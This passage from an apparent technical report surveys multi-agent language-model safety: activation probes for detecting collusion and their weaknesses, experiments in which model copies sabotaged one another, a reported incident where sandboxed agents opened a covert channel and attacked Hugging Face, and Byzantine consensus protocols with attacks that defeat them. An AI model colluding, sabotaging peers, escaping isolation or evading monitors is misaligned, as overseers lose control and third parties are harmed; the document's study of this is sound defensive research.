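Mythos 5 did well on both tests, however, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A model that is better at telling good reports from bad ones can improve on both. Anthropic also points to human institutions that make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. For a panel on access rights, the closest equivalent may be to require a source for every claim, not only when an agent withdraws a rejection. The other agents' trust in the agent making the claim then matters much less.

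### Detecting hidden collusion

Agents that collude may avoid saying so in any message that a monitor can read, so Rose and colleagues examined the models' *activations*, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it writes. They attached to every agent a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. They trained it to separate colluding agents from honest ones and combined the agents' scores into one score for the group.

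The NARCBench benchmark uses four open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), including Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss. In its core scenarios, four copies of a model form a committee and vote between two options. In half the runs, some copies are instructed to push the worse option and can plan in a private channel. The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

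| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Core committee votes, 50 scenarios | AUROC of 1.00 for every model |
| Card game with covert signals in public talk | AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for the best method on each model |
| Six unseen types of task, such as sabotaged code review | AUROC well above chance, but the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Collusion without any instruction | AUROC of 0.73 for the best of five methods, about 0.5 for three of them |

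The 38% figure is the most useful one for anyone who wants to run such a monitor, because operators will soon ignore an alarm that often goes off for honest groups. But it is imprecise, because the unseen tasks include only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In the last test, from another research group, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent accepted the other's work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents stated collusive reasoning in only 2 of those. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded on purpose or judged badly. Two equally lenient copies would produce the same record, which makes the low detection scores hard to interpret.

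Mohsin and Rahman found a more basic problem with NARCBench. Every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. They reused the 50 core scenarios and added agents that received the same instruction but refused. A NARCBench-style probe could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on examples that included refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction from the model's input.

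The timing of the test had also inflated the earlier scores. NARCBench's core test scores a committee after it has voted, when successful colluders can be identified from the votes alone. A rule that checked only whether agents voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without looking inside any model. When Mohsin and Rahman scored all collusion attempts before the vote, the NARCBench probe caught only 7% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

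Monitors that read only the conversation also have little evidence to use. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Activations, however, seem to carry some information about the decision itself. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without mentioning it in any instruction, their probes identified those agents almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), though the probes may partly have detected a trace of the training.

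The method also requires access to every agent's internals, and each model needs a probe trained on its own activations. An operator can arrange this for copies of an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to closed models generally do not share activations, so an operator who combines models from several of them would need each company to run a probe and report a comparable score. Provider diversity might therefore make collusion less likely but also harder to detect.

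### Shared weights and shared aims

Agents that run the same model can still have different goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each of several models, and copies of every model assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Most of the groups running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled the conflict. Among the groups running Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. A copy might have guessed sooner that the others were following different instructions if it had asked what it would do in their position.

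Copies of a model that share a goal can quickly start working together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security test found a way to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the channel and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

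Less is known about the roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the channel for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% took part, so most of the agents that did not join must have arrived later or stopped earlier. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

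### Mixed groups

None of these cases compares a group of copies of one model with a group of models from several companies. The Hugging Face attack involved two models, but both came from OpenAI. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude models.

Mixing models should at least make it harder for an agent to predict the others from what it would do itself. How much harder depends on how similarly different companies' models behave, and they are alike in many ways. The other problems in these experiments depend less on shared weights. The condition for sustaining a high price, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, applies to any sellers that can see one another's prices, whatever model they run. A fact available to only one agent also stays hidden until that agent mentions it, and a different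 model may or may not be more likely to do so.

A proper comparison would run the same tasks with groups of copies and with mixed groups whose members are about equally capable on their own. Otherwise, a mixed group could do better because it included a stronger model. On the hidden-profile tasks, Mythos 5 groups beat the next-best Claude model by almost 50 percentage points, a gap that could easily hide any effect of diversity. The comparison would also need groups of copies with different instructions and evidence, since much of the similarity Anthropic observed may come from giving every agent nearly the same prompt. If varying the prompts made copies disagree as often as different models do, a panel could gain some independence without a second provider.

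## Two experiments on whether language-model agents can reach agreement

Groups of language-model agents can fail to agree even when agreement is their only task, although copies of one model sometimes act alike without trying to. Two experiments from 2026 tested this with a deliberately simple problem in which the agents had to settle on the same whole number. No number was better than any other, and some of the agents could be Byzantine.

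### How the number game works

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each honest agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. Each round then had three steps:

1. Every agent reads a summary of the previous round, with each agent's number and a shortened version of its reasons, along with its own private notes.
2. It proposes a number and gives its reasons, and a program sends both to all the other agents.
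3. It reads the new proposals and votes to stop or continue.

The game ends when two-thirds of all agents, including any Byzantine ones, vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It has three possible outcomes:

- *Valid consensus*: the group stops, all honest agents hold the same number, and at least one honest agent started with that number.
- *Invalid consensus*: the group stops, but the honest agents hold different numbers or share one that none of them started with.
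- *No consensus*: the group reaches the 50-round limit without stopping.

An invalid consensus is a failure of safety, and running out of rounds is a failure of liveness.

The Byzantine agents were told to appear cooperative while keeping the honest agents from agreeing. They could not send different messages to different agents, forge another agent's identity or block messages. These limits make the problem easy for ordinary software. Every agent sees the same list of numbers, so if each honest agent ran a short program that picked the middle number, they would all agree after one round, however many Byzantine agents there were. The game therefore tests whether language models find and follow such a rule on their own.

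### Most failures are stalls

Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games without any Byzantine agents, using two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. The paper reports 25 runs per setting, but 600 games over 12 settings would be 50 each, and the paper does not explain the difference.

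The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of games when the prompt warned that Byzantine agents might be present, compared with 75.4% under the other prompt, which also halved the time to agreement. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that mentioning possible Byzantine agents harms liveness even when there are none. But besides omitting the warning, the other prompt told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another, so some of the gap may come from this reassurance. The warning prompt also contradicted itself, since one line said that all agents had to propose the same number and another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line would wait for any Byzantine agent to agree, which was never going to happen.

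Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one made the success rate collapse. Games usually failed by running out of rounds, and rarely by stopping with an invalid result. The groups with one, two and three Byzantine agents satisfy N ≥ 3f + 1, but the group with four has twelve agents, one short of the thirteen required.

The stopping rule accounts for some of these stalls. If every Byzantine agent refuses to vote to stop, the honest agents have to supply two-thirds of the whole group's votes themselves:

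| Byzantine agents | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. But adding just one Byzantine agent leaves the margin at two votes, so the stopping rule cannot explain why that agent did so much damage.

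A likelier cause is that each honest agent has to judge whether all the honest agents agree, without knowing which ones are honest. Suppose eight agents propose 24 and one proposes 31. The group should stop if the ninth agent is malicious, but continue if it is honest and just slow to agree. Replicas in classical protocols don't have to make this judgment. In PBFT, a replica proceeds once it holds 2f + 1 matching messages, whether or not the remaining replicas are honest.

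### Removing the highest and lowest numbers

Anand and Pappas tested whether a filter from classical consensus theory would help. Their main experiment used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. The agents again chose a number from 0 to 50, but they gave no reasons and saw only the previous round's numbers. Each game lasted a fixed number of rounds instead of ending by vote. To split the honest agents, some Byzantine agents had instructions to propose numbers near the top of the range and others near the bottom.

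With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven Byzantine ones. Without a filter, groups often failed with far fewer, and sometimes with none.

The filter is a small program that sorts the numbers and removes the f highest and the f lowest before an honest agent sees them. Here f is the designer's estimate of the largest possible number of Byzantine agents. Suppose there are nine agents and f = 2, and the proposals are

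17, 19, 22, 22, 24, 26, 30, 48, 49

where 48 and 49 come from the two Byzantine agents. Removing two numbers from each end leaves 22, 22, 24, 26 and 30. The average falls from 28.6 to 24.8, much closer to the honest agents' own average of 22.9.

Byzantine agents can get a number past the filter by making it less extreme. If they propose 25 and 29 instead, 25 survives. But no surviving number can be higher than every honest proposal. If a Byzantine agent's number survives, the filter has removed f others that were at least as high. At most f − 1 of those can have come from the other Byzantine agents, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same argument applies at the low end, so every surviving number lies within the range of the honest proposals.

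Anand and Pappas ran ten games for each combination of temperature and number of Byzantine agents. The table shows how often all the honest agents ended with the same number. With no Byzantine agents, f was zero and the filter removed nothing.

| Temperature | Filter | No Byzantine agents | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Off | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | On | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Off | 70% | 10% | 30% |
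| 0.5 | On | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | Off | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | On | – | 100% | 90% |

Percentages based on only ten games are unreliable. For example, with two Byzantine agents at a temperature of 0.5, unfiltered groups agreed in 10% of games in this test and 30% in another. But the filter's overall effect is too large to be noise. Across the six settings with Byzantine agents, groups agreed in 59 of 60 games with the filter and 17 of 60 without it. More time did not help unfiltered groups with six Byzantine agents, which never agreed whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

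A designer rarely knows how many agents are Byzantine, so Anand and Pappas also fixed f at 6 when the true number was zero, two or four. Filtered groups agreed in all 30 of these games, while unfiltered groups agreed in 60%, 30% and 20%, respectively. Filtering helped even with no Byzantine agents, when there was no attack to stop. Removing the six highest and six lowest of 15 numbers leaves only the middle three, so the agents had little left to disagree about. This suggests that most of the coordination came from the filter.

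The filter also kept working when there were too many Byzantine agents for the 3f + 1 bound. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that some attack can defeat such a group. The attack in this experiment was weak because the Byzantine agents did not know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which it removes. For example, nine Byzantine agents would bring the group to 24. With f = 9, the filter removes nine numbers from each end. Only some of the Byzantine agents push in each direction, so this removes all their extreme proposals and leaves six honest ones. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range.

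They also tried the filter on a network in which agents heard only from their neighbours. It made little difference there because the densely connected honest agents usually agreed without it.

### Two definitions of valid consensus

Both experiments report rates of "valid consensus", but they define it differently. The same events can count as a success in one and a failure in the other:

| What happens | Berdoz and colleagues | Anand and Pappas |
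|---|---|---|
| All honest agents hold 24 at the deadline, but too few ever voted to stop | No consensus | Valid |
| The honest agents settle on 23, a compromise that none of them started with | Invalid if the group stops | Valid |
| The honest agents all adopt 49 from a Byzantine agent, and none started with it | Invalid if the group stops | Valid |

The filter's near-perfect results are therefore not directly comparable with the 67.4% for Qwen3-14B. Only Berdoz and colleagues' results support the claim that most failures are stalls, because Anand and Pappas put every failure into one category.

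No protocol can guarantee that the stricter definition is met. Suppose nine agents announce nine different starting numbers, and one of the agents is Byzantine but otherwise follows the rules. Whichever number the group picks may have come from that agent, and nothing in the messages would show this. The filter can guarantee something weaker, which is that the surviving numbers stay within the range of the honest proposals. The group may still choose a number that no honest agent proposed.

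### Stronger models and mixed groups

No one appears to have published a rerun of either game with frontier models or with models from several companies. *Can Agents Agree*, a documentation page for the Swarms agent framework, does offer a version of Berdoz and colleagues' game for comparing models. The closest evidence comes from other games, most of them without Byzantine agents.

When every agent is honest, stronger models reach agreement much more often than weaker ones. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Gemini 2.5 models succeeded at least 99% of the time, compared with 67% for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model on this task. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 85% of these small networks but on almost none with 100 agents.

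Conflicting preferences make agreement harder. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents chose between red and blue. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices and earned £0.20 if everyone agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone agreed on the other, and nothing otherwise. In the six conditions that all the models played, groups running GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games, while across six older open-weight models, groups agreed in 2 of 1,080.

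GPT-5.6 Sol did worst when the network consisted of nine tight clusters of four agents, failing all 30 games played without messages. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours will keep its cluster's colour even if the next cluster has settled on the other one, so the group gets stuck. A panel in which every agent sees every vote would avoid this problem. The model succeeded elsewhere partly because it readily gave up its own preference to join a majority.

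Groups that mix models can also agree, but telling the agents which model the others run makes agreement harder. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, combined open-weight models from three to five families in games where the group had to elect a leader or vote members out. When the agents could see one another's model family, they tended to side with those that shared their label. The success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and decisions took about 30% more rounds. False labels and arbitrary colours also split the groups, so the cause was the label rather than any similarity between models. These averages seem to leave out the hardest setting, voting members out of a group of 25, where only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups and no labelled group finished in time. An operator that uses several providers can avoid this problem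 by keeping the record of which agent runs which model out of the agents' prompts.

Two studies add faulty agents to groups that include newer models, but they use a stag hunt, a game in which players gain from cooperating only if enough others also cooperate. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play with Byzantine agents that promise to cooperate and then don't. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which includes GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, reports that corrupted agents could reduce the group's success much more when the game required more agents to cooperate. These games show how honest agents respond to broken promises, not whether they can settle on one value. No study has yet tested whether one Byzantine agent could stall a group of current frontier models in the number game.

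### Putting the agreement rule in code

In the number games, language models had to judge whether the group had agreed, a job that ordinary code does better. A panel on access rights can avoid this by having each model write only a verdict and its reasons, while a program counts the endorsements and closes the vote at a deadline.

The program also needs a default for votes that fail to reach a quorum in time, and that default should depend on the request. Leaving an account unchanged is usually safe when the request is to widen its access. But when the request is to revoke a stolen key, every hour of delay helps the attacker, who may only need to stall the vote.

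The filter is a poor fit for such votes because it can discard a lone objection. If an endorsement counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the four agents might vote 1, 1, 1 and 0. With f = 1, the filter removes the rejection and one endorsement, leaving two endorsements. The clustering filter that Wolf and colleagues tested has the same drawback. Free text has no highest or lowest value, so filters for written answers, such as the one in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, need another way to compare them.

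The number games had no right answer, so they also leave open how well a group that agrees would judge an access request.

Code can stall too, especially when agents must agree without a trusted program to count their votes. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) asked a general-purpose coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to spend 20 rounds improving a protocol that keeps replicas in step. The versions from rounds 3 to 14 could become unavailable even while a majority of replicas was working. A coding agent with specialised tools, including software that checks proofs, produced a faster protocol with a machine-checked proof of safety. The proof does not cover liveness, so a protocol could pass the same check and never reach a decision.

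## Protocols that filter or weight the answers of language-model agents

A program that counts votes and enforces a deadline can stop a group from stalling, but it gives a careless agent as much say as a careful one. Four protocols from 2025 and 2026 try to give better answers more influence. They differ mainly in who decides how much influence an answer gets: the leader of the round, a separate group of evaluators, the agent that wrote the answer, or each agent that receives it.

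### Votes weighted by reputation

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, adapt PBFT by giving each agent a voting weight. In their system, Trusted MultiLLMN, the agent that receives the user's question leads the round:

1. The leader writes an answer and sends it to the other agents with the question.
2. Each of them writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it thinks its own is better and 1 otherwise.
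3. If the votes of 1, including the leader's own, carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, the leader combines them into a signed proof and sends it to everyone.
4. The other agents check the proof and confirm it. Once the confirmations also carry more than two-thirds of the weight, the answer is final and goes into a shared record.

An agent's weight is

α × (its share of all quality scores) + β × (its share of all trust scores), with α + β = 1

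The quality score reflects how good the agent's answers are, and the trust score reflects whether the agent or its device seems malicious. The leader updates both using its observations from the previous round. To set the first weights, Luo and colleagues had 15 volunteers rate ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Unequal weights change how many faults the group can tolerate. Luo and colleagues assume that at most f of N = 3f + 1 agents are Byzantine, and their proofs assume that those f agents hold at most f/N of the weight. This is true if all weights are equal, but the protocol is designed to make them unequal.

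Suppose four agents have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the heaviest is a Byzantine leader. It sends one answer to the agent with weight 0.3 and a different answer to the other two. If the leader endorses both answers and the others endorse the one they received, each answer has a total weight of 0.7, so both can get a valid proof. To rule this out, the Byzantine agents must hold no more than a third of the weight, however many there are. An agent could exceed that limit by answering well until its weight is high, then attacking. Even for honest agents, a good individual record may not predict whether several will fail together.

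In simulations, Luo and colleagues found their protocol more secure and efficient than existing ones, and they report that it gives better answers than a single model. They measure security by how often the leader gets the two-thirds support it needs. This measure is closer to liveness than to safety, because a wrong answer that most agents endorse would count as a success.

### Scores from separate evaluators

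A leader's answer can pass even when better ones are available. Suppose seven agents' answers are ranked from best to worst, and the agent with the fourth-best answer leads. The three agents with worse answers vote for it, so it wins a simple majority over three better answers. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, uses a case like this to argue for DecentLLMs, a protocol without a leader. It divides the agents into workers and evaluators:

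1. Each worker answers the question on its own. It broadcasts the answer through a protocol that stops it from giving different versions to different evaluators.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, on criteria such as factual accuracy, logic and whether it follows the instructions.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores, and each computes the geometric median of the scores for every answer.
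4. The answer with the highest combined score wins, and the evaluators send it to the user.

The design assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

The *geometric median* of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For points on a line, it is the ordinary median. To see why it resists absurd scores, suppose four evaluators score an answer on two criteria. Three honest evaluators give (17, 15), (15, 17) and (17, 17), and a Byzantine one gives (0, 0).

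| | Honest scores only | With the Byzantine score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (16.3, 16.3) | (12.25, 12.25) |
| Geometric median | (16.6, 16.6) | (16, 16) |

The four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross at (16, 16). The total distance to two opposite corners is smallest on the line between them, so the crossing point minimizes it for both pairs and is the geometric median. A Byzantine score of (10, 10) would give the same result, because making the score more extreme moves the mean but not the geometric median.

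On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo compares this with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote, but got those two figures without running the voting protocols, by assuming that the leader always has the worst-ranked answer that could still pass. A leader chosen at random would often have a better one. The evaluators, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were much stronger than the workers, which had at most 27 billion parameters. Asking one evaluator to answer the questions might have worked just as well.

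Even these evaluators scored unreliably. In one example with ten workers, the winning answer was right, but a wrong answer ranked fourth, ahead of two right ones. The Byzantine worker's answer came last. This was an easy case because the simulated Byzantine workers left obvious signs of tampering by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

Jo then kept eight honest evaluators and added Byzantine evaluators, which gave full marks to the Byzantine answer and zero to the honest answers. The group still chose a right answer with six Byzantine evaluators but chose the Byzantine answer with seven, although honest evaluators still outnumbered them. This matches the paper's formula, which sets the limit at six of fifteen, slightly stricter than requiring an honest majority. The Byzantine evaluators' identical scores all favor the same answer, while honest evaluators' scores partly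 cancel out when they disagree.

### Votes weighted by confidence

A group can do without evaluators if each agent's confidence in its own answer is a good guide to whether the answer is right. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, base a protocol called CP-WBFT on this idea and measure confidence with one of two probes:

- The *prompt-level probe* asks the agent to write a number from 0 to 1 after its answer.
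- The *hidden-level probe* reads the model's activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. Its training data were answers already marked right or wrong.

Each agent first answers the question and gets a confidence value. It then adopts the answer of a connected agent that is more confident than itself. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

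### The claim of six faulty agents in seven

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine, while the 3f + 1 bound allows only two. With the hidden-level probe, the group chose the right answer to all 30 questions, ten each on mathematics, safety and common sense, however the agents were connected.

The agents labelled Byzantine, however, were weaker models, not attackers, and the prompts described in the paper contain no instruction to deceive. In the prompt-level tests, one GPT-4o mini agent joined six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. In the hidden-level tests, one Llama 3.1 8B agent joined six Llama 3 8B agents.

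Many of the supposedly Byzantine agents gave right answers. In the prompt-level mathematics tests, the seven agents' average accuracy before they exchanged answers was between 59% and 70%, depending on the network. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right 52% to 65% of the time. On the safety questions, where initial accuracy was much lower, the prompt-level groups got only two to four of the ten questions right. The confidence value may also have measured the wrong thing on these questions, because the prompt asked agents how sure they were that they should answer the question, rather than whether their answer was appropriate.

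Zheng and colleagues had selected questions that separated the stronger model from the weaker one, and in the hidden-level tests exactly one answer in seven was right at the start. This would happen if the honest agent was always right and the others were always wrong, in which case the protocol only had to give the honest agent the highest confidence. That agent was also the only one running Llama 3.1, which had its own probe. If this probe gave higher values than the one for Llama 3, the group would choose the right answer even if neither probe could tell right from wrong. This is a real concern because the best probes in the common-sense tests classified only 75% to 78% of answers correctly, yet the group got every question right.

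A real attacker could fake the prompt-level confidence by writing 1.0. Faking the hidden-level value is harder if a trusted operator runs every model and reads its activations. But if each agent runs on its owner's computer, the owner can report any value.

If agents can fake their confidence, one dishonest agent can defeat the protocol. Suppose six honest agents answer 35 with confidence 0.95, and a seventh answers 40 with confidence 1.0. If the agents can all see one another's answers, the six honest ones switch to 40. Even if none of them switched, 40 would win because its only supporter reports higher confidence than the average supporter of 35.

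As in the number games, success against weak opponents does not contradict the classical bound. No rule that relies only on the messages could withstand six real attackers out of seven. One attacker could send exactly what an honest agent would send if the answer were 40, while the other five stayed silent. The group would then have one message for 35 and one for 40, and no way to tell which was honest. Agents that can check answers themselves are much better off, because one honest agent can supply the right answer and the others can recognize it.

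### Confidence judged by the receiver

The protocol in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), relies on this kind of checking:

1. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. The agents send one another their answers. Each receiver's own model solves the problem again and scores the answers it received.
3. The receiver considers only answers that scored below its own, and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
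4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then keeps or revises its own. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, six times in the tests.

F is the largest number of Byzantine agents that any non-Byzantine agent may be connected to. Here "Byzantine" includes weak agents that follow the rules but make mistakes. The network must also have enough connections to stay linked after every agent discards F answers. If seven agents are all connected to one another, F can be as high as three.

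The guarantee, similar to that of the filter for whole numbers, is that every answer a reliable agent keeps has scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the receiver's own model assigns the scores, so it may discard right answers that it misjudges. The paper describes this as a key weakness, since an overconfident agent could keep a wrong answer even if its neighbours were right.

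*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticizes CP-WBFT for assuming that Byzantine agents report their confidence honestly. In its tests, an adversary sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the average accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after the exchange, with all agents connected. The HMMT groups had four strong agents and three adversaries, and the other groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary.

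| Test | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 questions | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The collapse of CP-WBFT is what its decision rule predicts. On the AIME problems, one liar brought every strong agent down to zero.

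SAC did much better, but the attack was a weak test of it. The only kind of adversary in the paper answered a different question, and a model that solves the problem again can easily reject such an answer. A plausible wrong answer, or one containing text aimed at the scoring model, would be harder to reject.

SAC also mostly protected the strong agents without improving them. In four of the five tests, they finished slightly less accurate than they started, so a user with access to GPT-5.6 Sol would have gotten better answers to the HMMT problems by asking it once. Weak agents could gain more, as on MATH-500, where their accuracy rose from 42% to 55%. SAC leaves each agent with its own answer, so a panel would still need a vote to reach one decision.

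### When two answers count as the same

Most of these tests use questions answered by a number, a letter or a yes-or-no label, so a program can easily tell which agents agree. Free-text answers are harder to compare because two correct ones rarely match character for character. A protocol that counts agreement between them needs some test of whether they mean the same thing. Trusted MultiLLMN avoids this by having all the agents vote on the leader's text, and DecentLLMs by picking the best answer without counting how many agents gave it.

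Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol to measure how much depends on this test. Each agent reviews a factual claim and submits a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient") with its reasons and evidence. The protocol takes the most common verdict if it has at least 2f + 1 votes. A sentence encoder then converts each submission into a vector that represents its meaning.

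If at least 2f + 1 of the submissions for that verdict have vectors within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one, the certificate covers both the verdict and a rounded average of the vectors. Otherwise, if the verdict leads by at least one vote, the certificate covers only the verdict. Without that lead, the round ends without a decision.

Comparing the agents' reasons did not make the verdicts any safer. Suppose c of the N agents give the same verdict for similar reasons. At most N − c agents can support any other verdict, so the lead is at least 2c − N. Xu and Ounis show that the verdict is guaranteed to match that of the honest majority if c exceeds (N + f)/2. But in that case the lead exceeds f, so counting verdicts would give a guarantee without comparing reasons. In their tests, the full protocol and a certified majority vote reached decisions on exactly the same tasks.

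Xu and Ounis wrote 200 attacks in which an agent gives the right verdict for bad reasons, and compared two ways of detecting them, each set to reject 5% of honest submissions. A sentence encoder, which compares meaning, caught at most 8% of the attacks, while a simpler rule that compares wording without a trained model caught between 38% and 80%, depending on the attack.

The encoder failed because honest agents explained the same verdict in very different ways. In an earlier set of 40 attacks, one in ten honest submissions was more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the group, while a typical attack was 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A limit wide enough to accept nearly all honest submissions would therefore accept most attacks too. Requiring a stricter output format worked better, because it reduced the spread of honest submissions twentyfold and left the attacks as far from the centre as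 before.

For a panel on access rights, the most important difference between two answers may be only a few words, such as "for one hour". Xu and Ounis tested whether an auditor could use the stored average vector to tell a faithful summary of a decision from an altered one. They found that the vector helped somewhat when the reasoning had changed (AUROC of 0.770) but was not useful for detecting a change in scope (0.617). The panel should therefore put the account, the permission and the duration in separate fields that must match exactly.

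The rule for breaking ties can also determine the outcome. In one of Xu and Ounis's tests, with N = 10 and f = 2, five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Two Byzantine agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five each. The protocol's published rule broke ties in favour of "support", so the honest minority's verdict received a valid certificate. A quorum of seven, which the overlap argument requires for these values of N and f, would have prevented this, but the protocol required only 2f + 1 = 5.

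Xu and Ounis fixed the flaw by requiring a lead of at least one vote, but two Byzantine agents can still change the verdict in other cases. If four honest agents vote "insufficient", three vote "support" and one votes "refute", two false votes put "support" ahead by five to four. Only a lead of more than f votes guarantees that the winning verdict is the one most common among honest agents, but requiring it would leave more rounds without a decision.

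### Model calls and delay

Each extra judgment usually requires another call to a model. The paper on SAC gives a formula for the number of calls, and the other figures in the table follow from the steps of each protocol:

| Protocol | Model calls per question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | One per agent | 7 for seven agents |
| Trusted MultiLLMN | One per agent, plus one per follower if it compares answers in a separate call | 7 to 13 for seven agents |
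| DecentLLMs | One per worker and one per evaluator | 14 for seven of each |
| SAC | N(1 + 2T), where T is the number of rounds | 91 for seven agents and six rounds |

The hidden-level version of CP-WBFT adds no calls, but it has the same practical limits as the probes for collusion.

In Trusted MultiLLMN, followers communicate only with the leader, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of voting agents, while in PBFT it grows with the square. Luo and colleagues estimate the delay as 2NT, where T here is the time to send one message. This estimate leaves out the time the models take to write and compare answers, which is likely to be much longer.

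Jo reports a delay of about 221 seconds for DecentLLMs, regardless of how many agents are Byzantine. In simulations of leader-based protocols, the delay rose with each additional Byzantine agent. These simulations assumed the worst case, in which Byzantine agents lead consecutive rounds. Almost four minutes may be acceptable for a routine write-access request, but it is a long time to wait before revoking a stolen key.

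## How much independence different providers add

Weighting or filtering answers can help only if some agents are right when others are wrong. Designers use agents from different companies, hoping to make this more likely. Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago and found that people working separately can still make the same mistakes.

### Separately written programs that failed together

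In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program independently, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method relies on two versions rarely failing on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the programs, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

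Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

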